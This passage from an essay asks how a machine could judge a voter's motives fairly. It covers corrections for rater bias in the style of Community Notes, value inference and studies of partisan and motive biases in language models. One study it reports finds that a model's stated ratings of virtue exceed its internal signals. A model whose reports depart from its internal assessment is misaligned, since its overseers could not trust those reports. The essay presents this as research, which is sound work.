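where q is the item's true quality, v is its political slant and u is the judge's own leaning. (This leaves out random noise.) The same equation could describe ratings of voters' goodwill. The table borrows Gamba and colleagues' figures but replaces their two fact-checks with two voters. The left-wing voter has a true goodwill of 0.8 and a slant of −1, and the right-wing voter has a goodwill of 0.6 and a slant of +1.

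| Judge | Leaning | Rating of left-wing voter | Rating of right-wing voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Far right | 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The left-wing voter has slightly more goodwill but a much lower average rating, because this group of judges leans right. The average ratings equal the true goodwill of both voters only if the judges' mean leaning is zero. There is little reason to expect a mean of zero when judges volunteer, and most of the people who know Carol well may share her politics.

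### Correcting for each judge's bias

A more ambitious design would estimate each judge's leaning and remove its effect. Statisticians have long combined the judgments of unreliable judges in this way. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates the biases of groups as well as individuals. Its estimates were fairly accurate on artificial data in which the researchers had set the biases themselves. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes also estimating how closely each rater's ratings track quality, because a rater can agree with the consensus for purely ideological reasons.

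Gamba and colleagues prove that ratings alone can't support such a correction. Take any number γ, subtract it from every judge's leaning and add γ × v to every item's quality. The ratings don't change, because

(q + γv) + (u − γ)v = q + uv

With γ = 1, the judges' leanings become −1.5, −1 and 1, and the two voters' goodwill becomes −0.2 and 1.6. The right-wing voter now has far more goodwill, and the judge who seemed neutral is on the left. The ratings fit both versions equally well. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs, someone has to add an assumption, in this case about who counts as neutral.

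The type of algorithm behind Community Notes penalises large values to keep its estimates stable. Gamba and colleagues show that, under some simplifying conditions, this penalty puts the algorithm's neutral point between true neutrality and the average rater. An engineer who adjusts the penalty therefore helps decide whose view counts as unbiased, perhaps without noticing.

The model may also have too few dimensions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that Community Notes raters disagree along a second dimension, largely independent of left and right, which it provisionally interprets as trust in institutions. Trust in election officials might likewise divide Carol's judges as much as party does.

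Gamba and colleagues suggest using information from outside the ratings. Experts could label some cases, which would make their viewpoint the neutral one. For motives, the best labels would come from cases like Nixon's, where recordings settled the question, but these are rare and mostly involve scandals. The machine could instead accept only judgments that people on both sides make. It would then learn that Carol wanted the rule to pass, but probably little about why she wanted it.

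The machine could also ask judges what they thought of Carol before she voted. In another invented example, her opponents' odds that she wanted to reduce their votes rise from 2:1 before the vote to 3:1 after it, while her allies' odds rise from 1:9 to 1:6. The two groups now put the probability at 75 and 14 percent, but both multiplied their odds by 1.5, so they agree about what the vote was evidence for. Armstrong's shared machinery would produce this kind of agreement, and the machine can find it by dividing each group's later odds by its earlier odds.

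The machine still needs its own prior. It reaches 60 percent if it starts from even odds and 27 percent if it starts from odds of 1 to 4. Removing the judges' priors may also discard things they know. For example, an opponent might be suspicious because officials from Carol's party closed the polling station in the opponent's neighbourhood.

### Inferring values from other values

Judges may matter less if the machine can infer disputed values from undisputed ones. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) starts by noting that people care about many things their behaviour never reveals. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things nearly everyone values.

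In his main example, Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine will help, so a machine can infer that she values the vaccine. A simple version of his formula, rearranged, gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The sum covers every other outcome x that she thinks o would make more or less likely.

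Suppose that Carol doesn't value the identification rule for its own sake. She may value an honest election 10 points more than a dishonest one and believe that the rule raises the chance of an honest election by 0.3. Or she may value her party's victory 30 points more than its defeat and believe that the rule raises the chance of victory by 0.1. Either way the rule is worth 3 points to her, so knowing how much she values it doesn't reveal why. Knowing how much she values other things might. If she also supported fraud checks in places where her party was certain to win, a desire for honest elections would be the better explanation.

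This is an improvement, because it relies on more than the disputed vote. But the machine must already have read some of Carol's values correctly, and in politics her other values may be just as disputed. If it has learned from her opponents that she wants to beat them no matter what it takes, it will infer hostile wishes on one issue after another. People already agree about De Font-Reaulx's own examples, illness and scorpions.

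He leaves open what a machine should do when someone's wishes depend on a false belief, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless. Carol may want the rule only because she overestimates fraud. Opponents who consider her misinformed would want the machine to act on what she would want if she knew the facts. She might reasonably object that this ignores her vote.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should stop trying to add up everyone's preferences. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An assistant that helped voters fill in forms could then treat Carol and her opponents alike without knowing why any of them votes as they do. But the people negotiating the standards would still judge each other's motives, and people tend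 to think less of a proposal when they learn that their opponents made it.

### Language models as judges

Designers could also ask a language model to judge motives. These models learn from human writing, including what rival groups write about each other. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human text from the web, both differences were just under 70 percent.

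When Hu and colleagues trained some of the smaller models further on tweets by American partisans, these differences rose from 86 and 82 percent to 361 and 550 percent. In one model, removing positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the tweets kept the bias at about its original level or below. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased. Most of the 56 models are now very old, and the study measured the tone of sentences, not judgments of anyone's motives.

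Removing the bias after training may be harder. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) traced it to a small share of the connections inside four older models. Disrupting those connections reduced the bias but also made the models considerably worse at ordinary language tasks.

Language models given a social identity show some human patterns. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) found in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* that models predict stronger emotions in people who share their assigned race, nationality or religion. According to *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026), AI agents explain a failure differently depending on whether they are the actor or an observer, much as people do.

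Language models don't reliably copy human partisanship, however. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models. It found no strong positive correlation between the models' answers and people's across the experimental conditions. Several models failed to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some comparisons. But the main tests didn't assign the models a party, so they provide little evidence about how a model behaves when it is playing a partisan.

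In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had models play characters with a party affiliation, based on 526 American voters who had met in 2019 to discuss policy. Before and after reading balanced briefings, the characters rated statements about "those people" on the other side, for instance that they weren't thinking clearly. The real voters had become less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's characters became 0.50 points more hostile, whichever party they belonged to. Three other models' characters became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

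The comparison isn't quite fair, because the voters had also talked to each other, while the characters had only read. GPT-5.1's characters became 0.75 points less hostile even after reading about unrelated subjects such as the history of pasta, so their shifts are probably weak evidence of how partisans respond to arguments. The statements were mainly about competence, honesty and reasoning, not about what opponents want.

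Two studies tested motives directly. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and who either keeps quiet or reports it. The models broadly matched people's judgments of the doctor's character but attributed kinder motives to him. On a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower.

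Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found much the same pattern in four recent Claude models. They also examined the internal workings of a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, to see whether it detected more malice than it reported. It apparently did not, since its internal signal for malice was as weak as its ratings suggested. Its ratings for duty and concern for others, however, were higher than the corresponding internal signals. When people explained a similar case in their own words, 8.5 to 16.3 percent mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee had done. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1 percent of its answers, but in 55 to 93 percent when the story included a grudge.

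Neither study varied the doctor's party or other group memberships. No published study seems to have tested whether language models judge the motives behind the same act differently when a member of a rival party commits it. The closest evidence is about proposals. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributed real Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions to different parties and asked models how they would vote. GPT-4o-mini was consistently less favourable to a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party.

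How charitably Gemma rated the doctor seems to have depended on whether he had done the right thing. When he kept quiet about the fraud, it rated his sense of duty and his concern for others lower than people did. If other models behave the same way, their descriptions of Carol's motives may depend on how they rate identification laws. A model that was equally charitable to everyone would describe Carol and her opponents much as their respective allies do.
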